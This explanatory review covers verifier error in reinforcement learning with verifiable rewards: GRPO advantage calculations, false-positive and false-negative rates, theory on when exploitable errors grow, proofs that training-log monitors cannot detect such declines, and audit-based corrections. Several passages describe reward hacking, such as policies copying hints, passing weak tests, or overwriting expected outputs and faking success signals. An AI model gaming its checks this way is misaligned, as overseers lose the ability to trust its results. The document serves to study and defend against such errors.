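# Detecting and reducing verifier error in training with verifiable rewards

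## How automatic rewards are computed and where they go wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer can check, mainly mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem several times. A checking program, the *verifier*, marks each attempt, usually with 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced the name. It kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older technique in which a second neural network scores the outputs, but replaced that network with a verification function. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of work on verifier error, reports that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models.

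Automatic verdicts are inexpensive and need no human marker, but verifiers are software and can be faulty. Some reject correct answers written in an unexpected notation, and others accept programs that fail on inputs the tests don't cover. The training algorithm has no other information about correctness, so it treats mistaken verdicts the same way as correct ones.

### From a problem to an update

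Suppose the training data include this maths problem: what is the probability that two fair dice add up to a multiple of 3? Twelve of the 36 possible throws qualify, so the answer is 1/3, and the data hold this as the *reference*, or trusted answer. The *policy*, the language model in training, receives the problem and produces a group of separate outputs, called *rollouts*. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 per question, but this example has eight. Each rollout contains some reasoning and then a final answer inside a box, so that a program can find it. Four rollouts end in 1/3, one in 12/36, and three in wrong fractions.

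A crude verifier that compares the boxed text with the reference character by character accepts the four rollouts with 1/3 and rejects the rest, including 12/36. (Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, illustrate wrongful rejection with this same pair of fractions.) The verdicts then go to the training algorithm. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, proposed. It gives rollout number *i* in a group of *G* an *advantage*:

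$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the dice example, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each rejected one gets −1. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one token can contribute to the update, and the original version adds a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model.

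Training therefore discourages the reasoning of the rollout that answered 12/36 as strongly as that of the three wrong ones. An error-free verifier would have accepted five rollouts, giving each an advantage of about +0.77 and each of the three wrong ones about −1.29.

Suppose a coding problem asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. Many different programs are correct, so the verifier runs each one on *test cases*, which are inputs with known correct outputs. Here the inputs are [3, 1, 2], [5] and [0, 7, 7]. Of eight rollouts, three are correct and three fail a test. The other two start with a "largest so far" of 0 and replace it whenever they find a larger number. They pass all three tests, but for the list [−4, −2] they return 0 instead of −2. The verifier accepts five programs, each of which gets about +0.77, so the update makes the incorrect method more probable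 along with the correct one. With a perfect verifier, the two incorrect programs would have received about −0.77.

This verifier gives a reward only if every test passes. Developers can instead set the reward to the share of tests passed, as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner et al., 2026) does. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports trying both rules for the open language model Olmo. The second rule can partly accept a program, so describing the verifier's verdicts as simply right or wrong no longer quite fits.

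GRPO compares each rollout only with others for the same problem, so the effect of a verifier error depends on the rewards those other rollouts receive. If all eight rollouts in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The Olmo team discard such groups and sample others. If all eight programs are wrong but the verifier accepts one, that program's advantage is +2.65, far more than a correct program gets in a group where half succeed. If all eight are correct but the verifier rejects one, that program's advantage is −2.65.

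Some of that size comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the rewards agree. The Olmo team leave out the division because it inflates the advantages of questions that are too easy or too hard. Without it, the lone wrong program would get an advantage of +0.875. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that leaving it out also gives less weight to hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may be valuable to learn from.

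### Three families of verifier

Gupta and Joshi group verifiers by what they compare an output with. *Answer checkers* extract the final answer, standardise its notation and use string rules, numerical tolerance or algebra to test whether it equals the reference. For mathematics, the Olmo team use SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, which can recognise 12/36 and 1/3 as the same number.

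*Execution-based checkers* run the output. The main example is test suites for programs. This family also includes proof checkers for formal languages such as Lean, in which a machine can check every step of a proof.

*Model-based judges* are language models that read an output, usually alongside a reference, and give a verdict. They are used for outputs that rules can't check. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), rules check boxed maths answers and test cases check programming problems, while a model decides whether an output matches a free-form reference answer. The Olmo team likewise use a judge model to score chat tasks between 0 and 1. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*, arguing that they are prone to *reward hacking*, where a policy collects reward without doing the task.

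### Where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi locate four points in the training loop where errors can arise, and the two problems above can illustrate all of them.

- **The reference.** If the answer key gives 1/4 for the dice problem, even a perfect comparison rejects every correct rollout and accepts any that repeats the key's mistake. A key can also be incomplete, for instance when it lists one root of an equation that has two.
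- **Answer extraction.** A program that takes the last number in the text will read "1/3, or 0.33 to 2 decimal places" as the answer 2. Settings matter here as well, such as whether the extractor insists on a box.
- **The checker, the tests or the judge.** The character-by-character comparison fails on 12/36, and the three test cases contain no list of negative numbers.
- **Access to the checker.** If the policy's program runs in the same environment as the tests, it may be able to overwrite the expected outputs, or to end the process with a signal that the training software takes for success. The tests themselves may be excellent.

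Fixing one stage of the reward pipeline does not fix errors in the others. Adding more tests, for example, will not correct a bad answer key. Researchers can also study the stages separately. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses an exact checker built from written rules and seven degraded versions of it, each with one stage corrupted, for example by noisy extraction or an outdated copy of the rules.

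### Counting errors

Suppose we know the *true reward* for each of 1,000 outputs, meaning the reward a faultless verifier would give, and compare it with the reward the actual verifier gave.

| | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 320 | 30 | 350 |
| Verifier rejects | 80 | 570 | 650 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The 30 wrong outputs that the verifier accepts are *false positives*, and the 80 correct outputs that it rejects are *false negatives*. All the usual measures are calculated from these counts.

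| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (FPR) | share of wrong outputs accepted | 30/600 = 5% |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | share of correct outputs rejected | 80/400 = 20% |
| Recall | share of correct outputs accepted, or 1 − FNR | 320/400 = 80% |
| Precision | share of accepted outputs that are correct | 320/350 = 91.4% |
| Accepted-error share | share of accepted outputs that are wrong, or 1 − precision | 30/350 = 8.6% |
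| J (Youden's index) | 1 − FPR − FNR | 0.75 |

The FPR and the accepted-error share are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, but they can differ widely because the accepted-error share also depends on how good the policy is. Suppose the FPR stays at 5% and the FNR at 20%, but only 100 of the 1,000 outputs are correct, as might happen early in training on hard problems. The verifier then accepts 80 correct outputs and 45 wrong ones, so the accepted-error share is 36%. If 800 outputs are correct, it accepts 640 correct and 10 wrong, and the share drops to 1.5%. The FNR is similarly easy to confuse with the share of rejected outputs that are correct. In the table, that share is 12.3% (80 of 650), while the FNR is 20%.

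J combines the two rates into one number, the average reward for a correct output minus the average reward for a wrong one. For this verifier, it is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. J is 1 for a faultless verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, and negative when wrong outputs earn more on average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad et al., 2026) calls J the verifier's net discriminative power and builds a theory of learning on it. Nobody has the true reward for every output, so researchers estimate the two rates and J from samples regraded by people or a stronger checker.

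### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two verifiers with identical tables can still err in very different ways. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and not on the problem or anything else about the output. For example, a network fault might lose one verdict in fifty, and the training software might record each lost verdict as a 0. Every correct output then has the same 2% chance of being marked wrong, whatever the policy writes. The FPR and FNR of random errors therefore stay constant through training. Cai and colleagues assume random errors in their mathematical model, though they acknowledge that real errors can depend on content. Plesner and colleagues similarly caution that their controlled experiments draw new noise each time a problem comes up, and so do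 not model errors that a verifier makes consistently.

A *systematic* error recurs whenever the output or the problem has a certain property. The rejection of 12/36 is an example, because the crude checker rejects every unreduced fraction. The policy can learn to avoid this error by reducing its fractions, which lowers the FNR without any change to the verifier.

Systematic false positives have the opposite effect, because the policy is rewarded for producing them. Gupta and Joshi call such an error *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The program that starts from 0 triggers an error of this kind. It appeared in two of eight rollouts and earned a positive advantage both times, so it should appear more often after the update. The three tests would also accept a program that fails only on lists of more than a million numbers, but training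 can't reinforce that program if the policy never writes it. An FPR measured before training is an average over the policy's outputs at that time, so it doesn't show which wrong outputs will become more common.

### What counts as correct

All these measures depend on a standard of correctness that someone has to choose. Gupta and Joshi note that designers usually count a response as correct if its final answer is correct. DeepSeek-AI used this standard in *DeepSeek-R1*, basing the accuracy reward on the result and deliberately placing no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Under that standard, a rollout that miscounts the dice throws twice but reaches the correct answer of 1/3 by luck is a true positive.

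Other papers count a correct answer with faulty reasoning as an error. In a physics example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model picks the right option in a question about magnets after deciding that two poles attract each other, although the picture shows them repelling. The paper classes this output as a false positive. *FAPO* (2025) uses a separate term, "flawed positives", for correct answers with unreliable reasoning.

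The choice of standard changes the error rates even if the verifier's verdicts stay the same. If 60 of the 320 correct outputs accepted in the table rely on faulty steps, and the stricter standard reclassifies only those, the false positives rise from 30 to 90, the FPR from 5% to 13.6% and the accepted-error share from 8.6% to 25.7%. The same difficulty arises with code. Many test suites include cases meant to penalise slow programs, as the Olmo team mention, and rejecting a slow but otherwise correct program is a false negative only if speed was not part of the task. Two published error rates are comparable only if they use the same standard.

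### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use theoretical models to predict how a given rate of verifier error should affect learning, but the predictions hold only if real errors resemble those in the model. To measure how often a verifier errs in practice, they relabel a sample of the outputs it graded, and the estimate is only as accurate as the new labels.

Constructed cases don't need a second grader, because the correct verdict is known in advance. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites a correct answer without changing its meaning, so that any rejection must be a false negative, or changes its meaning, so that any acceptance must be a false positive. Similarly, if a deliberately wrong program passes a test suite, that pass must be a false positive. These cases show which mistakes a verifier will make, but not how often a policy's own outputs would trigger them. Test-building experiments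 also measure whether additional tests catch more wrong programs without rejecting correct ones.

Developers' reports on their training pipelines show which filters and repairs people apply at scale. They give less evidence of what each repair contributes, because full training runs are expensive; the Olmo team say that cost kept them from testing every choice of data and algorithm separately. The best evidence of how errors affect the trained model comes from controlled runs that change only the verifier. Egashira and colleagues insert errors into a faultless verifier, which lets them follow the true reward at every step. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) concerns false positives that were already present in a deployed test suite. Inserted errors make cause and effect easier to establish. Errors in a deployed suite have to be found first, but they are closer to what developers face.

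## What theory says about error rates and training records

A verifier's error rates are most useful to a developer if they predict how training will affect the policy. When the errors are random, J alone predicts whether the policy should get better or worse.

### Why J scales the learning signal

If a verifier's errors are random, a wrong output earns an average reward equal to the FPR, and a correct one earns J more. Writing *r* for the verifier's reward and *r*\* for the true reward (0 or 1), one line covers both cases:

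$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \mathrm{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. If a fraction *m* of the group is correct, the expected average is FPR + J*m*, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[r - \bar{r} \mid r^*] = (\mathrm{FPR} + J\,r^*) - (\mathrm{FPR} + J\,m) = J\,(r^* - m)$$

A verifier without errors would give *r*\* − *m*, so random errors multiply the expected signal by J. The separate FPR term cancels because it adds the same amount to every output's expected reward.

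The verifier in the earlier table of 1,000 outputs has a J of 0.75. In a group of eight with three correct outputs, a perfect verifier gives each correct output a reward, minus the group mean, of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. This verifier gives 0.469 and −0.281 on average, though the values in any single group may be far from these averages.

Gupta and Joshi point out that J is the exact factor only if the algorithm subtracts the mean without then dividing by the standard deviation. With the division, in a large group where three-eighths of the outputs are correct, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong outputs is 77% of what a faultless verifier would produce, which is close to J. If 95% are correct, it is only 38%. A faultless verifier would then give nearly identical rewards, and dividing by their small standard deviation would widen the gap. This verifier's false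 negatives keep its rewards more varied, so the division widens its gap much less.

### A prediction about J, and a test with flipped verdicts

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues turn this result into an equation of motion. They follow *w*, the probability that the policy answers a given problem wrongly, assuming large groups and small updates. In the simplest version, with one kind of correct output and one kind of wrong output,

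$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, *w* falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If J is zero, *w* has no tendency to move. If J is negative, *w* rises towards 1, and more training makes the policy worse. A policy that never produces a correct output stays where it is, because there is nothing to reinforce.

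The paper describes the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. At a J of 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps. The "rate, not fate" result holds only when training has no penalty for drifting from a reference model. With the penalty, *w* settles somewhere between 0 and the reference model's error probability, and more training won't bring *w* to 0. A lower J leaves *w* closer to the reference model's value.

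To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated a test suite's verdicts as correct and flipped them at random at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight rollouts per problem and no drift penalty. The table gives the share of 594 validation problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, the share was about 12.8%.

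| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the prediction, including the collapse just below zero. The predicted endpoints remain untested because the runs stopped while the noisier ones were still behind, and the paper makes no claim about where those would have finished.

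At a J of 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives, by 1.4 percentage points. The paper links this gap to the last stage of learning, but its theory predicts the opposite. The remaining errors should shrink in proportion to 1/*t*² if there are no false negatives and 1/*t* if there are some, so the verifier with only false positives should do better.

Another possible explanation comes from σ in the equation. Suppose the policy gets a problem wrong 87% of the time, as the untrained model does on average. The verifier with only false positives accepts about 74% of outputs, so rewards vary a lot and dividing by σ shrinks the advantages. The verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4%, so rewards are rare and each counts for more. In large groups, learning would start about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives. With groups of eight, many of which would contain no reward,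 the factor is about 1.25. Once the policy solves more than half its attempts, learning is faster with the false positives. False positives may therefore do more harm than false negatives only on hard problems, and a difference of 1.4 points at one value of J is weak evidence for a general rule.

Other experiments with random rewards fit the equation less well. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from rewards unrelated to correctness, which means J was zero. Correct rewards produced a gain of only 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with the same random rewards. One explanation is that GRPO's clipping rule reinforced behavior the Qwen model already had, an effect the equation treats as negligible. Another is that the test problems were in the model's training data. The cause is still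 disputed, but a rise in benchmark scores doesn't prove that J is positive.

The assumption that errors are random matters more. Suppose the 30 false positives in the earlier table all come from one recurring mistake that the verifier always accepts. That mistake then receives a reward of 1 every time, while correct outputs receive 0.80 on average. The verifier therefore rewards the mistake more than correct outputs, even though the FPR is still 5% and J is still 0.75.

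### When false positives gain on correct outputs

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, drop the assumption of random errors. Their verifier is deterministic and accepts every correct output, so its only errors are false positives, which they call hacks. Every output is therefore correct, a false positive or rejected. Let *c*, *f* and *n* be the probabilities that the policy produces each kind. Training raises the probability of acceptance, *a* = *c* + *f*, and that objective does not distinguish *c* from *f*.

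The accepted-error share is *q* = *f*/*a*. It can rise while the average reward rises, and correctness falls whenever the loss from a growing share outweighs the gain from more acceptance. To find out when the share grows, Moya and colleagues model training as gradient flow, meaning that the policy continuously follows the exact slope of the average reward. The share then grows if and only if

$$(s_f - s_c)\cdot(s_c - s_n) + q\,\lVert s_f - s_c \rVert^2 > 0$$

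Here *s* with a subscript is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the log-probability of that kind of output fastest.

The second term is never negative, and it grows with *q* because false positives influence the update more when they make up more of the accepted outputs. The first term, which the paper calls leakage, can have either sign. Suppose correct programs differ from rejected ones mainly by being short, and the accepted wrong programs are shorter still. An update that favours short programs then helps the false positives most, and leakage is positive. If the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones disfavours false positives, leakage is negative and can keep the share of false positives from growing.

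In the simplest case, where each kind has one output with its own parameter, the condition reduces to *f* > *c*. The group of programs for finding the largest number in a list had three correct rollouts and two false positives. In this toy model, an update would make both kinds more common, but the correct kind would gain faster. Real policies share parameters between outputs, so these counts alone don't determine which kind gains faster.

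Moya and colleagues show this in a contextual bandit, a simplified learning problem where each choice earns its reward at once. Theirs has eight prompts, each with 16 possible responses of each kind, and the policy starts with a two-thirds chance of acceptance. When half the accepted responses were false positives at the start, correctness fell throughout training. With 30%, it rose and then fell, and with 10% it kept rising. But changing only the features of the rejected responses could determine whether a policy that started at 30% improved or got worse. The share of false positives among accepted responses before training is therefore a warning sign, but it can't by itself predict whether the policy will improve.

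They then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair but at least one wrong digit elsewhere, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject.

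Over 20 rounds of GRPO, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. At the start, the verifier accepted every correct output and about 56% of the wrong ones, so J was about 0.44. By the end, J was almost zero, though the verifier hadn't changed. A verifier with no false negatives can't have a negative J, so the equation for random errors would have predicted improvement at every step.

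### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what a monitor can guarantee when it checks training logs for such a decline. Their monitor has access to every prompt, output and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters, its gradients and anything a computer can calculate from them.

The proofs compare two definitions of correctness that fit the same verdicts. In the earlier largest-number problem, one definition assumes that lists never contain negative numbers, so a program can safely start from 0 and all five accepted programs are correct. The other allows any numbers, which makes two of the five wrong. We can imagine training twice, once under each definition, with the same starting policy and random seed.

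The training software never uses the definition, so in the first step of both runs it draws the same problem, samples the same programs, receives the same verdicts and makes the same update. The two records therefore match after that step. Each later step depends only on the record so far and the seed, so the records continue to match.

- **Detection.** A monitor that reads only the record must raise an alarm in both runs or in neither, so it is mistaken in one. Adding randomness to the monitor doesn't help, because its rate of detection under one definition equals its rate of false alarms under the other.
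- **Identification.** Suppose the monitor knows that some accepted outputs are wrong and has to find them. Take any definition under which the policy produces both correct outputs and false positives, and swap the two labels on every accepted output. Both versions contain errors and both produce the same record. For any accepted output, the monitor has at least a 50% chance of being wrong under one version.
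- **Selective control.** A training method might reduce false positives without finding them all. But the swap also exchanges *f* and *c*. An update that lowers *f* without lowering *c* under one version lowers *c* without lowering *f* under the other. No method that uses only the record can guarantee the right result under both.

More logging doesn't help, because the extra entries would also be identical. Penalties for drifting from a reference model don't solve the problem either, although they limit the damage. If *K* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ), the probability of a false positive can differ from the reference's by at most √(*K*/2). When *K* is 0.02, that is 10 percentage points in either direction.

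*Rate or Fate?* advises developers to measure J early and not to expect more computing power to fix a verifier whose J is zero or negative. But J can't be calculated from the training record either, because it depends on the FPR, and the record doesn't show which accepted outputs are wrong, so someone has to check a sample of outputs by other means.

These results limit what a monitor can guarantee, but they don't imply that every monitor fails on every task. A monitor may happen to be right about which definition applies. The limits also follow almost directly from letting the monitor assume nothing about what "correct" means. Anyone who reads the largest-number problem knows that a list can contain negative numbers, which rules out the first definition. The proofs are still useful because they show that any successful monitor must rely on some knowledge of this kind, whether or not its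 designers say so.

### Correcting training with audits

In Moya and colleagues' usage, an *audit* reveals whether an accepted output is correct. The obvious use of audits, training the policy away from the false positives they uncover, can also suppress correct outputs, because both kinds of output depend on the same parameters.

Their *projected audit correction* avoids part of that cost. Let *g* be the gradient of the acceptance probability, which is the direction ordinary training follows, and let *h* be the gradient of the probability of audited false positives. The method adds to each update

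$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

where λ sets the strength. The subtraction inside the brackets removes the part of *h* that lies along *g*. To first order, the correction therefore leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged. Acceptance is the sum of *c* and *f*, so whatever the correction takes from false positives it must add to correct outputs.

If the audits cover every false positive the policy produces, and the correction is stronger than the pull of the reward towards false positives, *f* falls and *c* rises. Under further assumptions, the accepted-error share obeys

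$$q(t) \le B + (q(0) - B)\,e^{-\lambda\kappa t}, \qquad B = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}$$

Here *D* limits how strongly the reward raises the share, and κ measures how effectively the correction lowers it. The effect of the starting share decays exponentially, and the bound approaches *B*. If the reward keeps raising the share, some false positives may remain, but a stronger correction lowers *B*.

Auditing everything would amount to having a better verifier, so the practical question is how well partial auditing works. If the developer audits each accepted output with probability 1/4, the method counts each false positive it finds four times. The resulting update has the right direction on average, as long as every accepted output has some chance of being audited. Small samples make the estimate noisy, so an individual update can still go the wrong way.

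In the digit task, the correction reversed the decline. Test correctness reached 97.2% when every accepted output was audited, compared with 2.2% under plain GRPO. Auditing a quarter of them gave 95.2%, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of about 293.

The projection, however, did not improve the final result. The simpler version, which subtracts *h* directly, ended slightly higher, at 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter of the auditing. The projected version learned faster, reaching 85.0% by round 5 on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for the simpler version. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the audit labels. The experiment didn't test the simplest use of those labels, which would be to change an audited false positive's reward to 0 and run GRPO as usual.

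The test was also favourable because the audits were always right, the task had one obvious shortcut, and each run produced only 320 outputs. Seventy-two audits is more than a fifth of that total, and having people check the same share of outputs in a large training run would be expensive.

### Which assumptions matter, and what gets around the limits

The theory assumes gradient flow, a fixed verifier and no false negatives. The growth condition and the guarantee behind the correction depend on gradient flow, whereas practical training uses sampled gradients and finite steps. The three limits don't depend on it, because their proof applies to any training algorithm that uses only the record.

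Allowing false negatives doesn't help the monitor, because more definitions of correctness then fit the verdicts. It also weakens the correction, because total correctness could fall even as false positives decline. This would happen if the policy lost correct outputs that the verifier rejects more quickly than it gained correct outputs that the verifier accepts. The problem is a practical concern with answer checkers that reject many valid notations.

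The limits assume a fixed verifier, but developers often improve a verifier during training. If a developer adds a test with a list of negative numbers halfway through, the two definitions of correctness no longer fit the verdicts equally well. The limits no longer apply because the developer used knowledge of the task that the old tests didn't cover. Human labels, trusted reference solutions and stronger checkers also add outside information, as do estimates of the verifier's error rates, which some methods use to correct the rewards.

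Other monitors collect no new labels and rely on an assumption about what wrong outputs look like. Moya and colleagues mention some that inspect a model's written reasoning and others that measure how much reasoning the model needs to pass the verifier. The text is already in the training record, and the outside information is the assumption that an output that passes after very little reasoning was probably produced by a shortcut. That assumption may be right for a particular task, but a monitor built on it would wrongly flag a policy that has found a valid short solution.

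## Relabelling samples of graded outputs

A developer can estimate a verifier's false positive and false negative rates by having a more reliable labeller, such as a human expert or a stricter checker, regrade a random sample of graded outputs. Moya and colleagues used *audit* to mean checking accepted outputs, but estimating both rates also requires checking rejected ones.

### From audited samples to error rates

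Suppose a policy has produced 10,000 rollouts and the verifier has accepted 4,000 of them. The developer draws 200 at random from the accepted rollouts and another 200 from the rejected ones. A labeller marks each as correct or wrong, following a written standard and without seeing the verifier's verdict, which could sway the decision. The developer then scales the results from the first sample up to all 4,000 accepted rollouts, and those from the second up to all 6,000 rejected ones.

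| Verdict | All rollouts | Audited | Labeller disagrees | Estimate for all rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 4,000 | 200 | 10 are wrong (5%) | 200 wrong, 3,800 correct |
| Rejected | 6,000 | 200 | 30 are correct (15%) | 900 correct, 5,100 wrong |

The estimated error rates follow from the last column:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{200}{200 + 5100} \approx 3.8\%, \qquad \mathrm{FNR} = \frac{900}{900 + 3800} \approx 19.1\%, \qquad J \approx 0.77$$

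The scaling matters because the audit covers one in 20 acceptances but only one in 30 rejections. Calculating the rates directly from the 400 labels would give an incorrect FPR of 5.6% and an incorrect FNR of 13.6%.

An audit measures the verifier's error only on outputs from the policy that was sampled. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier that works without reference answers had an FPR of 32% on a weak model's outputs and 83% on a strong model's. A developer therefore needs to repeat the audit as the policy improves.

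### Why auditing only acceptances is not enough

If the developer had audited only the accepted rollouts, it would have found an accepted-error share of 5% but couldn't have determined the FPR, which also depends on how many wrong rollouts the verifier rejected. The FPR would be 3.2% if all 6,000 rejections were right, and 100% if they were all mistaken, because the 200 wrong acceptances would then be the only wrong rollouts. Similarly, an audit of rejections alone can't determine the FNR, which also depends on how many correct rollouts the verifier accepted. In one such audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct, but this doesn't mean the FNR was 38.5%.

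*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,862 attempts by frontier models at tasks from five software benchmarks and audited the 4,487 that the benchmarks' own tests had accepted. For each accepted attempt, a model agent listed the task's requirements, looked for any that the attempt might violate, and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and the attempt failed it. A second agent then discarded tests of behavior that the task hadn't asked for. If a task only implied a requirement and most of the models ignored it, Yao and colleagues blamed the task description and didn't count the attempt as wrong.

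They found that 1,545 of the accepted attempts (34.4%) were wrong. The first five columns below come from their results. The last column is the lowest FPR consistent with those results, which assumes that every rejected attempt was wrong.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted | Found wrong | Accepted-error share | Lowest possible FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 22.7% |
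| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 26.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 23.5% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 23.8% |

The accepted-error shares differ by a factor of seven, but the lowest possible FPRs are nearly the same. Yao and colleagues note that the two highest shares belong to benchmarks whose developers wrote new tests to avoid weak ones, and conclude that careful test design doesn't remove the problem. That may be true, but the higher shares don't show that these tests are worse than the older ones, because most attempts on DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon fail, so a similar FPR produces many more errors for each correct acceptance.

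The true FPRs could still differ widely, because some rejected attempts may be correct. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. If many of the 195 rejected attempts on that benchmark were correct, its FPR would be well above 23.8%. Checking this would require auditing the rejected attempts.

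### How precise an audit is

In the worked example, a standard 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) for the 5% accepted-error share runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. For the 15% of rejections that were correct, it runs from 10.7% to 20.6%. The error rates combine the two samples, and a large-sample approximation gives these intervals:

| Measure | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
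| FPR | 3.8% | 2.1% to 6.7% |
| FNR | 19.1% | 14.5% to 24.8% |
| J | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.83 |

A developer can get similar intervals without algebra by *bootstrapping*. A program redraws 200 labels, with replacement, from each of the two samples and recalculates the rates. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results for each rate form its interval.

Nearly all the uncertainty about the FPR comes from the small number of wrong acceptances, which is only ten. If the developer audited another 200 acceptances and found another ten errors, the interval would shrink to between 2.5% and 5.7%. Auditing another 200 rejections would hardly change the interval, though it would make the estimate of the FNR more precise.

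Sometimes an audit finds no errors at all. If the true error share is *p*, the probability that *n* independent labels include no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If relabelling a sample of 200 accepted outputs finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is below about 1.5%, though it may not be zero. This bound uses the approximation 3/n, where n is the sample size. For very small samples the approximation is poor, and the exact formula is better.

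Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, audited a small sample of their verifiers' acceptances and rejections. They trained a model to disprove false mathematical statements by producing counterexamples. Each statement has its own verifier, a program written by a different language model. These programs use heuristics and finite checks that are incomplete in theory, so the researchers relabelled verdicts on real outputs instead of reviewing the code. An author with graduate training in the relevant mathematics judged 177 outputs and agreed with 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections.

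The two wrong acceptances were 2.0% of acceptances (95% interval 0.5% to 6.9%). The paper calls this a "false-accept rate", but it is an accepted-error share. The FPR and FNR also depend on how often the verifiers accept. The trained models succeeded on about half of the test statements. At that acceptance rate, the FPR would be about 2.0%, the FNR about 2.6% and J about 0.95.

These are good results, but the audited verifiers may be better than the ones used in training. All the audited outputs were for test statements, and each test statement's verifier had already accepted a counterexample proposed by the model that wrote it. About two-thirds of the statements used for reinforcement learning had no such confirmed counterexample.

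### Rollouts that share a problem

The intervals above assume that each audited output is independent evidence. Rollouts for the same problem often aren't independent, because they share a reference answer or test suite and tend to use similar notation. For example, if the verifier can't parse the reference answer, it may reject all eight rollouts in a group, and relabelling them would uncover only one fault.

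Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how strongly errors cluster. The data were 24,998 groups of eight answers to maths problems, all from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The measure was the *intraclass correlation* ρ, which is 0 if errors are no more alike within a group than between groups, and 1 if the verifier always errs on either the whole group or none of it. The estimate was 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.56. A formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent outputs that would carry as much information as a group of *k*:

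$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

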